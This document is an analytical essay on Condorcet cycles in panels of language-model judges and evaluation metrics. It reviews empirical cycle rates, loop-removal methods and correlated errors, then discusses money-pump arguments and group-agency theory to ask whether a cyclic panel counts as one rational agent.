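The most useful figure would be the share of panels of language models whose majority preferences contain a cycle.

Zhao and colleagues collected data that could be used to calculate a cycle rate, since their agents ranked every answer to each question. They compared ten ways of choosing an answer, two of which use pairwise votes. Minimax picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, and Ranked Pairs accepts the largest majorities first, much as Condorcet proposed. The main findings concern accuracy and robustness and don't include a cycle rate. For example, most voting rules improve results with as few as three agents.

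Anyone with the agents' rankings could still count the cycles. For comparison, if three agents rank four answers at random, 17.0% of panels have at least one cycle (98 in every 576, by direct count).

Readers could detect some cycles even from just the winners under each rule. Minimax and Ranked Pairs both choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so if they choose different answers and no votes are tied, the panel had a cycle. This test misses many cycles, including any in a panel with three options and three majorities of different sizes, where the two rules always agree.

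### Three small judges and ten responses

*Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied cycles first in single judges and then in a panel. Llama3-70B wrote ten responses to each problem in two benchmarks, HumanEval (164 programming problems) and MATH (competition mathematics), and GPT-4o compared the responses in pairs. GPT-4o's preferences contained at least one cycle on 64% of the HumanEval problems and 38% of the MATH problems.

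These rates are for one judge, GPT-4o, and they are high partly because each problem has ten responses. If coin flips decided each of the 45 pairs, about one problem in ten million would have no cycle. Ten responses also form 120 triples, of which at most 40 can be cyclic if there are no ties. The 64% figure could therefore mean that anywhere from 0.5% to 21% of triples are cyclic.

Position bias may also have raised the 64% figure. To select responses, the researchers asked about each pair in both orders. They define the strength of a preference as the votes in one direction minus the votes in the other, so two conflicting verdicts cancel out. But their pseudocode keeps both verdicts, which creates a loop between two responses. If they counted such loops, some of the 64% reflects only the order in which the responses appeared.

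For the panel, the researchers used three smaller models, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, to judge ten responses written by Qwen2-72B. Their method, called GED, has three steps:

- Add up the judges' votes on each pair of responses.
- Remove enough pairwise results to break every loop, while losing as few votes as possible. (An exact solution can take too long to compute, so they use a fast approximation.)
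- Rank each response by how many others it beats, either directly or through a chain of wins.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't report how often the combined preferences were cyclic, and neither does the 2024 version of the paper. The 2024 version shows two panels on HumanEval problems, and both had cycles. In one, response 9 beat response 4, which beat response 3, which beat response 9, and there were longer loops through responses 2 and 7. Removing the single result that put 4 above 3 broke all of these cycles. Removing one result was also enough in the other panel. These examples show that a real panel of language models can produce cyclic preferences, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the method, so they can't be used to estimate how common cycles are.

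The table compares the quality of the selected responses before and after loop removal, using the percentage of correct answers on two benchmarks and the average score over all five.

| Who selected the response | HumanEval | MATH | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B alone | 62.2 | 74.3 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B alone | 67.2 | 74.4 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2-7B alone | 61.6 | 74.5 | 52.3 |
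| All three, loops kept | 69.3 | 74.3 | 54.9 |
| All three, loops removed (2024) | 70.7 | 75.6 | 56.1 |
| All three, loops removed (2026) | 71.9 | 76.6 | 57.0 |

Before any loops were removed, combining the three judges raised the average score about two points above that of the best single judge. Removing the loops added another one or two points. On HumanEval, that second gain is two to four problems out of 164. The scores with loops removed are higher in the 2026 version, while the scores with loops kept are unchanged. The later algorithm uses the number of votes behind each result to help order the responses, which may explain the difference.

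Hu and colleagues infer from such gains that most cycles are noise, but tie-breaking may be a simpler explanation. Each response in a cycle beats all the others through some chain of wins, so the ranking step gives them equal scores and breaks the tie by the order of their labels. If the version that keeps cycles uses the same step, removing them replaces an arbitrary choice with one based on votes. That should help even if the cycle came from a real disagreement about what makes a good response.

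The scores also don't suggest that combining the judges had already removed the cycles. Removing loops raised the average score of each small judge on its own by 0.9 to 1.3 points, and the panel's by 1.2 points in the 2024 version and 2.1 in the 2026 version.

A theorem in both versions guarantees that the method probably recovers the true order if there are enough judges, they err independently, and each is wrong on fewer than half of the pairs. Three judges are far too few for this guarantee to apply in practice. Suppose ten responses have a true ranking and each judge is wrong on 30% of the pairs. With N judges, the theorem implies that the chance of recovering the ranking is at least 1 − 90e^(−0.02N). This bound is negative, and therefore uninformative, with fewer than about 225 judges, and it reaches 95% at about 375.

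### Metrics as voters

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed counts. The voters are metrics such as accuracy and speed, and in the main experiments the options are language models. Each metric ranks the models, and one model beats another if a majority of the metrics rank it higher. The data come from HELM, a project that records several metrics for each model, and cover 23 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects.

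On the subject of formal logic, three of the models form the standard three-agent cycle:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of the three metrics. The last result is hard to take seriously, because GPT-3.5 wins by being 0.08 seconds faster and producing output a fraction of a byte shorter, while GPT-4's accuracy is 25 percentage points higher. Majority voting gives all three metrics equal weight and ignores the size of the differences.

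Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects (89%). For each subject, they searched every set of three metrics out of six and every set of three models with complete data, which makes up to 30,800 combinations with 22 models. A single cycle was enough to count the subject, so the 89% is not the share of combinations that were cyclic.

Random rankings would produce cycles at least as often. If three metrics ranked 22 models at random, about 86 triples of models would be cyclic on average, and the search could try 20 sets of three metrics. We would therefore expect to find a cycle in practically every subject. The results from the 51 subjects show that cycles exist in these data, but not that they are common.

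The same researchers also measured how often majority preferences are actually transitive, using 83 fixed sets of three to nine models and many combinations of metrics. The preferences were transitive in 93.7% of the 198,702 cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. The remaining 6.3% aren't all cycles, because ties can occur when the number of metrics is even.

With exactly three metrics and no ties, every failure of transitivity is a cycle. The rate then depends almost entirely on which metrics vote:

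| Metrics | Cases with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 0% |
| Two accuracy metrics, one efficiency metric | 0.06% |
| One accuracy metric, two efficiency metrics | 19.2% |

The accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly an answer must match the correct one, so they rank the models almost identically. Any two of them can outvote an efficiency metric on nearly every pair of models. The combined ranking is transitive because it is close to an accuracy ranking.

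The researchers repeated the test on two older collections of datasets, PMLB and OpenML, where the options are classifiers. The last column below uses the chances of no winner under impartial culture, which for HELM are averaged over the mix of set sizes.

| Data | Metrics | Options | Cases with a cycle | No Condorcet winner | No winner with random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Accuracy, time, length | 3 to 9 models | 19% | 16% | 11% |
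| PMLB | Accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 6 classifiers | 19% | 5% | 20% |
| OpenML | Accuracy, training time, test time | 7 classifiers | 50% | 24% | 24% |

On PMLB, where the three metrics measure related things, a winner is missing much less often than with random rankings. On OpenML, a winner is missing no less often than with random rankings, and on HELM, more often. The HELM result is possible because accurate models tend to be slower, so the metrics partly oppose each other. However, the same models appear in many of the HELM sets, so the cases aren't independent, and a few unusual models could have a large effect.

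Of the 40 OpenML datasets with cycles, 21 still had a Condorcet winner. On 18 of the other 19, the researchers could narrow the choice to a smaller group of classifiers that each beat every classifier outside the group.

### Reversals and single-peaked metrics

The researchers also ranked models by their average place across the metrics, which is equivalent to the Borda count. On high school world history, they ranked 15 models this way and then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's place for time but not GPT-3.5's. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. As with the cycles, this figure counts subjects with at least one reversal, and isn't the chance that adding a given model reverses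 a given pair.

They also tested whether the metrics' rankings were single-peaked, a condition that rules out cycles. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. This was true of 411 of the 415 combinations that used only accuracy metrics, but of only a third of those that included an efficiency metric.

Within individual subjects, 69% of the cases were single-peaked, compared with 35% for random rankings. Under the stricter requirement of single-peakedness in every subject, 41% of combinations qualified. That share depends partly on how the researchers broke ties. They used alphabetical order for every metric, which can make rankings look more alike than they are. When they broke ties at random instead, the share fell to 30%.

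None of the 80 OpenML datasets was single-peaked, yet half of them had a transitive majority ranking.

### Four models and 75 ways to score them

A study of financial language produced a much more orderly result. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four leading language models label 253 company replies to investors' questions on a five-point scale from strong refusal to strong commitment. They used five versions of the instructions, three settings for output randomness, and five metrics. Each of the 75 combinations can rank the four models, so each acts as a voter.

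The researchers dropped two metrics that couldn't separate the models reliably. One counts an answer as correct if it is within one point of the right label, and a program that always answers "weak commitment" would score 91% on it. The other uses accuracy on the worst category, but the rarest category has only two examples. The Borda count, Ranked Pairs and the Bradley–Terry model all gave the same order with the remaining three metrics, but disagreed about the two closest models with all five.

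These three rules can agree even when the votes contain a cycle, so their agreement doesn't prove that the remaining votes had none. In the earlier group of seven agents, three rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. The Borda count gives A 8 points, B 7 and C 6. Ranked Pairs accepts A over B and B over C, each by five to two, and drops C over A. The Bradley–Terry order follows each option's total pairwise votes, which are also 8, 7 and 6. All three rules return A, B, C, although C beats A by four votes to three.

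To rule out a cycle, the researchers would need to report the majority result for each of the six pairs of models. If 75 voters ranked four options at random, the majority results would contain a cycle about a quarter of the time. But the actual voters are far from independent, because several metrics score the same set of labels.

### The figures side by side

The table includes two earlier results for comparison.

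| Study | Voters | Options | Rule | Result | With random choices or rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, single judge | GPT-4o alone | 10 responses | Pairwise choices | A cycle on 64% of HumanEval and 38% of MATH problems | Almost 100% |
| Hu and colleagues, panel | 3 small language models | 10 responses | Sum of pairwise votes | No cycle rate | About 6.7 cyclic triples per panel |
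| Zhao and colleagues | Agents that rank every answer | Multiple-choice answers | Ten methods | No cycle rate among the main findings | A cycle in 17% of panels with 3 agents and 4 answers |
| Gordienko and colleagues, search | Any 3 of 6 metrics | Any 3 of up to 23 models | Pairwise majority | At least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects | Practically all 57 |
| Gordienko and colleagues, fixed sets | 3 metrics | 3 to 9 models or classifiers | Pairwise majority | No winner in 5% to 24% of cases | No winner in 11% to 24% |
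| Chang and colleagues | 75 scoring methods | 4 models | Three ranking rules | Same order after two metrics were dropped | A cycle in about 26% of cases |
| Kohli | 9 language models | 2 or 3 labels | Most votes | One label per judge, so no pairwise results | Not applicable |
| Xu and colleagues | 805 instructions, judged by GPT-4-Turbo | 20 models | Average preference | None of 1,140 triples cyclic | 8.8% of triples |
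| Barbaro and Kurella | Survey respondents | Parties or candidates | Pairwise majority | 5 of 8,099 triples cyclic | 8.8% of triples |

No study in the table gives a cycle rate for a panel of different language models. The closest case is the panel of three small judges, for which we have only the two examples. The rates for metrics are a poor substitute because developers usually pick metrics to measure different things, while judges typically receive the same instructions.

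### Why the rates differ

With more options, cycles become more likely, and patterns that rule them out, such as single-peaked preferences, become rarer. In the HELM data with three metrics, the share of single-peaked cases fell from 93% with three models to 59% with five and 33% with seven. But the number of options can't be the only factor. Cycles appear in 19% of the PMLB datasets, which compare six classifiers, and in 50% of the OpenML datasets, which compare seven.

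How much the voters differ seems to matter more. Classifiers that rank high on accuracy tend to rank high on robustness too, but often not on computing time. Within the HELM results, replacing one of two accuracy metrics with an efficiency metric raised the rate of cycles from 0.06% to 19.2%. In the elections and the averaged AlpacaEval judgments, large numbers of voters ranked the options similarly enough to prevent nearly all cycles.

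Cycles are also more likely when options are close in quality, because small errors can reverse a result. Gordienko and colleagues tested this by taking the HELM cases that had a transitive ranking and resampling the exam questions 10,000 times for each subject. On average, the whole ranking stayed the same in only 76% of the samples, and 5.6% had no transitive ranking. Some of the reported cycles may therefore depend on which questions happened to be in the exam. Chang and colleagues similarly estimate that, with 253 items, an accuracy difference of less than about four points between two models can't be distinguished from noise.

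The ten responses that the panel of small judges compared were probably very close in quality, since one model, Qwen2-72B, wrote them all. On HumanEval, 58% of its responses were correct, so each set of ten contained nearly six correct programs on average. A cycle among the correct programs would make the panel look inconsistent but wouldn't affect its score, because any choice among them is right.

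The judge's instructions may also contribute to cycles. The criteria in the HumanEval prompt were correctness, efficiency, readability and coding standards. If two programs are both correct, the judge has to weigh the other criteria, which can conflict just as accuracy, time and length can. The MATH prompt listed only correctness, completeness and clarity, and GPT-4o had fewer cycles on that benchmark. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation. Researchers could test it by asking the judge about one criterion at a time.

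### Shared errors

A panel of language models may have few cycles simply because its members make the same mistakes. Kohli compared the errors of nine judges on three sets of questions. On the main set, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into the earlier figure of about two independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

If the correlation stayed at 0.39, adding more judges could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The first five judges provided 90% of the independent information in the panel of nine.

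Because the judges' errors overlapped, the panel's majority answer was right only 72% of the time on the main set, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such question. Shared difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each question, explained only 7% of the shortfall.

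The panel also did no better than its best member:

| Question set | Panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because a developer may not know in advance which judge will be best. But even with access to the correct answers, standard methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

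Kohli's judges chose labels rather than ranking options, so the study provides no direct evidence about cycles. Shared errors should make cycles rarer without making a panel more accurate, but this is an inference, not one of the study's findings. If the common ranking is correct in the earlier panel of three, where each agent gives that ranking half of the time and a random one otherwise, each agent is right on 75% of the pairs.

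| | Panel has a cycle | Panel is right on a given pair |
|---|---|---|
| Judges err independently | 2.8% | 84% |
| Judges always give the same ranking | 0% | 75% |

A developer who used the lack of cycles as a sign of quality would choose the worse panel.

The inference assumes that each judge has a ranking. If single judges are cyclic, shared errors can have the opposite effect. If a judge has a ranking of three options but independently reverses each pair with a probability of 10%, its choices form a cycle 9% of the time. If three such judges share the same ranking and err independently, they outvote most of each other's mistakes, and the panel has a cycle only 2.7% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the panel's rate stays at 9%.

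Researchers should report each judge's cycle rate as well as the panel's, using the same options and the same rule for ties. If the panel's rate is much lower than the judges' rates, the judges' inconsistencies are cancelling out. If the judges have almost no cycles but the panel has many, disagreement between the judges is causing them.

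## Whether a panel with cyclic preferences can count as one rational agent

Suppose a panel's majority relation contains a cycle that isn't caused by noise or position bias. The panel then seems not to be one rational agent, even if each of its members is, because a rational agent has transitive preferences. If that is right, we shouldn't try to predict what the panel will do by attributing goals to it.

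The argument that a panel with cyclic preferences can't count as one rational agent works only if there is a reason why a rational agent can't have such preferences. It also assumes that the majority relation is the panel's preference, which is less obvious than it seems.

### The money pump

The usual reason for requiring transitivity is the money pump. In the standard three-agent cycle, agent 1 ranks the options A, B, C, agent 2 ranks them B, C, A, and agent 3 ranks them C, A, B. Let the options be plans for a project. The panel currently has plan A and a small budget. Every agent would rather save money than spend it, but a few dollars never change which of two plans an agent prefers. A trader now offers three swaps for a dollar each:

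| Swap | In favour | Against | What the panel then has |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | Agents 2 and 3 | Agent 1 | C, and $1 less |
| C for B | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 3 | B, and $2 less |
| B for A | Agents 1 and 3 | Agent 2 | A, and $3 less |

The panel ends up back at plan A, where it started, and has lost $3. Each agent voted for two of the three swaps, but majority voting has left all three with a result they like less than keeping plan A and the $3.

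The panel can lose in this way without a trader. If each change of plan takes an hour of work, and the agents vote again whenever one of them proposes a change, the panel can cycle through the same plans and lose an hour with each change.

### Foresight and an answer to it

An obvious reply is that a sensible panel would foresee the third swap. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) sets out this reply using backward induction, working out the last decision first and using it to make the earlier ones. The paper discusses one person with cyclic preferences, but the reasoning also applies to a panel if the agents know all the offers and each other's rankings.

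If the offers stop as soon as the panel refuses one, a panel that looks ahead pays only $1. At the last offer, it would swap B for A, so accepting B at the second offer means ending up with A and $3 less. Agents 2 and 3 would rather stay with C, so the panel would refuse the second offer. Accepting C at the first offer therefore means keeping C, which agents 2 and 3, a majority, prefer to A even after paying the $1.

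This works only because a refusal ends the offers. Rabinowicz had earlier designed a three-round pump in which the trader repeats any offer that the agent refuses. If our panel refuses the first offer, it will accept the next two and end up with B. If it accepts the first, it will also accept the other two and return to A. Agents 1 and 3 prefer A to B even after the extra payment, so a panel that looks ahead accepts every swap and loses $3.

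The weak point of this second pump is backward induction itself. The method predicts what the panel would do even after a vote that no rational panel would have taken, and an agent that had just watched such a vote might reasonably stop trusting its predictions. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore designed a simpler pump that doesn't depend on such predictions. The panel has plan A, and the trader makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the panel accepts one:

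1. Pay $1 to keep A.
2. Swap A for B, for free.
3. Swap A for C, for free.

At the third offer, the panel would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and agents 1 and 2 would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and paying $1 for A. Agents 1 and 3 prefer to pay, so the panel spends a dollar on the plan it already had. Every move that backward induction recommends here ends the offers, so it is enough to assume that the agents stay rational, and expect each other to stay rational, as long as nobody has voted irrationally.

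The loss can be much larger. If a one-cent difference never reverses a preference, no matter how much the panel pays in total, the panel will pay just over a million dollars at the first offer in a version with about 100 million possible offers.

Which pump works depends on how the agents vote:

| | Agents judge each offer on its own | Agents look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Three paid swaps, ending at a refusal | Loses $3 and ends with A | Pays $1 and ends with C |
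| Pay to keep A, then free swaps | Pays nothing and ends with C | Loses $1 and keeps A |

A short-sighted panel escapes the second pump because all three agents refuse to pay for what they have, agents 1 and 3 then refuse B, and agents 2 and 3 accept C.

### Deciding one offer at a time

Calling the panel irrational is odd when none of its agents has made a mistake. Agents 1 and 3 pay the dollar because the panel would otherwise choose B, which both of them like less than A. They are protecting themselves from a different majority, whereas a single person who pays in this way is protecting herself from her own later choice.

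All three agents would gain from agreeing to refuse every offer and keep A for free. But agents 2 and 3 would want to break the agreement at the third offer, when they could get C. The panel loses money because its members can't hold each other to the agreement.

Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, similarly concludes that money pumps in general work only on an agent that decides each issue separately. An agent that chose a whole sequence of responses at once would never pick the three paid swaps, since refusing them all leads to the same plan for free. He therefore thinks the argument supports only a conditional recommendation, to avoid cyclic preferences if you are going to decide issues one by one.

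He also points out that cyclic preferences between pairs of options don't prevent a rational choice from the whole set. He calls a cycle benign if the agent would still find at least one option worth choosing when considering them all together, and vicious if it wouldn't. A panel that has agreed on a backup rule for cycles arguably has the benign kind.

People often find it hard to commit in advance. In *Money pump with foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) accepted that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, who makes a plan and sticks to it, but argued that rationality doesn't require resoluteness. Commitment may be easier for AI agents, because a developer can write software that takes one vote on the whole sequence of choices and never reopens it. The software would have to keep to that vote even though a majority of the panel always prefers some other option in the cycle.

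So the first premise is fairly strong for a panel that votes afresh on every proposal and weak for one that can commit itself. (Brandl and Brandt also reject it for groups that can choose any mixture of the options.)

### The order of votes

Cyclic preferences also give power to whoever decides the order of the votes. Suppose the panel votes on two of the plans, and the winner then faces the third. Any of the three plans can win:

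| First vote | Second vote | Winner if agents judge each pair on its own | Winner if agents look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Winner against C | C | B |
| B against C | Winner against A | A | C |
| A against C | Winner against B | B | A |

If the agents vote for the plan they prefer in each pair, the plan that enters last always wins. If they look ahead, a different plan wins, but the person who sets the order still has power over the result. In the first row, the agents can predict that A would lose to C in the second vote and that B would beat C. The first vote therefore decides whether C or B wins, so agents 1 and 2 vote for B. Agent 1 does so although A is its favourite, because A can't win and it likes C least.

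Some voting orders can even lead the panel to choose a plan that every agent likes less than another on the list. Suppose a fourth option is plan A with a needless $1 expense. If the panel votes, as in the money pump, on A against C, then on the winner against B, and then on that winner against the fourth option, it chooses the fourth option, although all three agents prefer plain A.

### Whether the majority relation is the panel's preference

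A deployed panel usually has a fixed procedure. If its software always compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, the panel chooses C when it receives all three plans. If C is unavailable, it chooses A. To a user who sees only these results, the panel seems to rank C first, A second and B third. The cycle shows up only if the user offers B and C alone, because the panel then chooses B.

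Other software could remove even this inconsistency. In the earlier group of seven agents, Ranked Pairs gives the order A, B, C, although four of the seven prefer C to A. The software could compute this order once, save it, and use it to answer every later question about the three options. If a user asked for a choice between A and C, the system would pick A. Its choices would then be transitive, and the money pumps above wouldn't work on it. The agents' rankings would be unchanged, so their majority relation would still be cyclic.

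A cycle in a panel's majority votes may not show that the panel itself has cyclic preferences, and this seems to me the most serious gap in the argument against counting it as one rational agent. Researchers say that a language model prefers the option it picks more often, whatever goes on inside it. If we treat a panel the same way, its preferences are what the whole system chooses, including the effects of its agenda and tie-breaks. The majority relation describes the votes that go into the system, and a cycle there may or may not appear in its choices.

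The American economist James Buchanan (1954) raised a more basic objection in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*. He criticized Arrow for judging decision rules by whether their results are rational for society as a whole. He wrote that voting rests on "the philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility". Arrow proved only that no rule meets all of his conditions. The economist who blogs as DBx (2017) therefore goes too far in *Quotation of the Day…*, which quotes Buchanan's sentence and adds that Arrow proved there is no such thing as the will of the people.

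Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, argue that only individuals choose, and that a group decision is the result of a rule combining their choices. They see no reason to expect such results to be orderly, or to think it would be desirable if they were. On this view, a panel isn't one rational agent, whether or not its preferences are cyclic.

Buchanan and Tullock allow one exception. If a group's members share certain goals, it can be useful to call its actions rational when they serve those goals. Many panels of language models meet this condition because the developer gives every agent the same task. When several judges all try to pick the program with the fewest bugs, we can reasonably ask whether the panel's choices serve that aim. Buchanan's objection is much stronger when the agents act for different users who want different things.

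Dropping the requirement that a group's choices be consistent with one another doesn't avoid the problem Arrow's theorem raises. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, reports that a very similar impossibility holds without that requirement.

### The discursive dilemma

Groups can be inconsistent in their judgments as well as their preferences. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit made this problem central to their account of group agents, set out most fully in a 2011 book. Suppose a panel of three agents has to decide whether to release a software patch. All three agree that the panel should release it if and only if it fixes the bug and breaks nothing else.

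| | Does it fix the bug? | Is it free of side effects? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for releasing the patch, and a majority still votes against releasing it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

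A Condorcet cycle has the same structure. The statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" can't all be true if "better than" is transitive. Each agent in the three-agent cycle accepts two of them and rejects the third, but a majority accepts each one.

The order of the questions can matter here too. Suppose the panel takes the questions one at a time and makes its last answer consistent with the first two. If it starts with the two reasons, it has to release the patch. If it first decides that the patch fixes the bug but shouldn't be released, it has to conclude that the patch has side effects, although two of the three agents think it has none.

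One solution is for the agents to vote only on the reasons and for the software to work out the decision from those votes. The panel then releases the patch even though two agents oppose it. The result no longer depends only on whether each agent favors release. If agent 2 had instead thought that the patch had no side effects but didn't fix the bug, it would still have opposed release. But the majority would then have voted that the patch didn't fix the bug, and the panel wouldn't have released it.

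According to List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, formal results suggest that, in general, a group may be able to have consistent attitudes only if its attitude on an issue depends on more than the members' attitudes on that issue. This closely parallels violating Arrow's independence condition, as the Borda count does when it uses the agents' views of C to help decide between A and B.

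List notes that in extreme cases a group can hold a view that none of its members shares. Suppose the patch must also meet a third requirement, that it is easy to undo, and each agent thinks it fails a different one of the three. Every requirement then passes by two votes to one, so a panel that votes only on the requirements releases a patch that all three agents would have held back. It would be strange to blame any of the agents for this. List argues that members are responsible for what a group does only if they played certain roles, such as knowingly carrying out the action, authorizing it or designing the organization. Here the obvious candidate for responsibility is the developer who chose the voting rule.

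### What a group agent needs

List's conditions for being an agent don't mention transitivity. An agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on the second in light of the first. He adds that groups and AI systems must meet certain standards of rationality to function well, but an agent can function imperfectly. Most people in Osborne and Rubinstein's survey violated transitivity at least once, and we still consider them agents.

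Disagreement among a group's members doesn't count against its being an agent either. List argues that we have a provisional reason to think firms and states are agents, because economists and political scientists can't explain what they do without treating them as agents. A firm can pass this test even while its directors argue about its aims. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street don't pass it, because treating them as one agent doesn't help explain what they do.

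List suggests that we can regard a group agent as an artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. A panel of language models is an organized group whose members are electronic. By his test, a panel of three judges has a weak claim to be an agent, because anyone with the three rankings and the voting rule can work out its choice exactly, with little need to refer to the panel's own goals. A judge panel may also do nothing except return a verdict. The claim is stronger for a system of several hundred agents that plans, writes and tests software over many days. No one could realistically follow every message in such a system, but asking what it is trying to achieve might predict its next step quite well.

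A cycle weakens that kind of prediction only for the options in the cycle. Suppose the system's votes form a cycle among three ways of organizing its code, but every agent ranks deleting the user's files last. We can't say which of the three the system prefers, but we can still be confident that it won't vote to delete the files.

### Transitive panels that are not one agent

Passing a transitivity test proves little by itself. With only three options, even choices made by coin flip usually fit a ranking, so a useful test needs at least five or six options.

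Even perfectly transitive choices over a long list of options may come from one dominant model. If the software always follows agent 1, the output is as transitive as agent 1's ranking. Agent 1 may well be a rational agent in this case, but the panel is not, because the other members could hold any views, or be switched off, without changing any choice.

Averaged scores are a harder case. Suppose three agents work for three competing companies, never communicate, and each score a list of proposals on a fixed scale. The software picks the proposal with the highest average. Its choices are transitive however much the agents disagree. Averaging can also create a ranking from one model's inconsistent answers. The system chooses as a single agent would if that agent cared about the average score, so someone who thinks agency is a matter of behaviour could accept it as one agent, at least for these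 choices. List's conditions require more, including beliefs about the world and the capacity to act on them, and a program that averages three numbers has neither.

### What a fair behavioural test would vary

A test for cycles alone can't distinguish these systems. The table shows the results that further tests would give if the agents hold the three rankings of the standard cycle. These results assume that the scores stay the same when the list of options changes, and that the Borda count breaks ties alphabetically.

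| System | Do its choices on separate pairs form a loop? | Does the order of votes matter? | Can removing a losing option change the winner? | Does one model decide everything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes in sequence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Borda count | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Copying one model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Average of fixed scores | No | No | No | No |

The Borda count forms a loop on separate pairs because it is the same as majority voting when there are only two options.

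Researchers should therefore vary the panel's members, the order of the votes, the list of available options, and the order in which each prompt presents those options. If they have the agents' rankings, they can reverse one agent's ranking and rerun the rule to see whether the result changes, without calling the models again. A model is dominant if the output always follows its ranking, whatever the other models' rankings are. This check needs profiles in which the models disagree, which may be scarce if their errors are as strongly correlated as those of Kohli's judges.

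Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that losing money to someone with more information isn't a sign of irrationality, so a money-pump test should give the agents the full schedule of offers from the start. Researchers should use both the paid swaps and the offer to pay for keeping A, because a far-sighted panel escapes the swaps and a short-sighted panel escapes the offer. They could add sets of connected questions, like those about the patch, to check whether the panel's decisions fit the reasons it accepts.

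Most people would call GPT-4o a single system, even though its choices contained at least one cycle on 64% of the HumanEval problems. Researchers should therefore test each panel member on its own, using the same tests, options and number of repetitions as for the panel. If the panel is at least as consistent as its members, its cycles are no better evidence against treating it as one agent than theirs are against treating each member as one.
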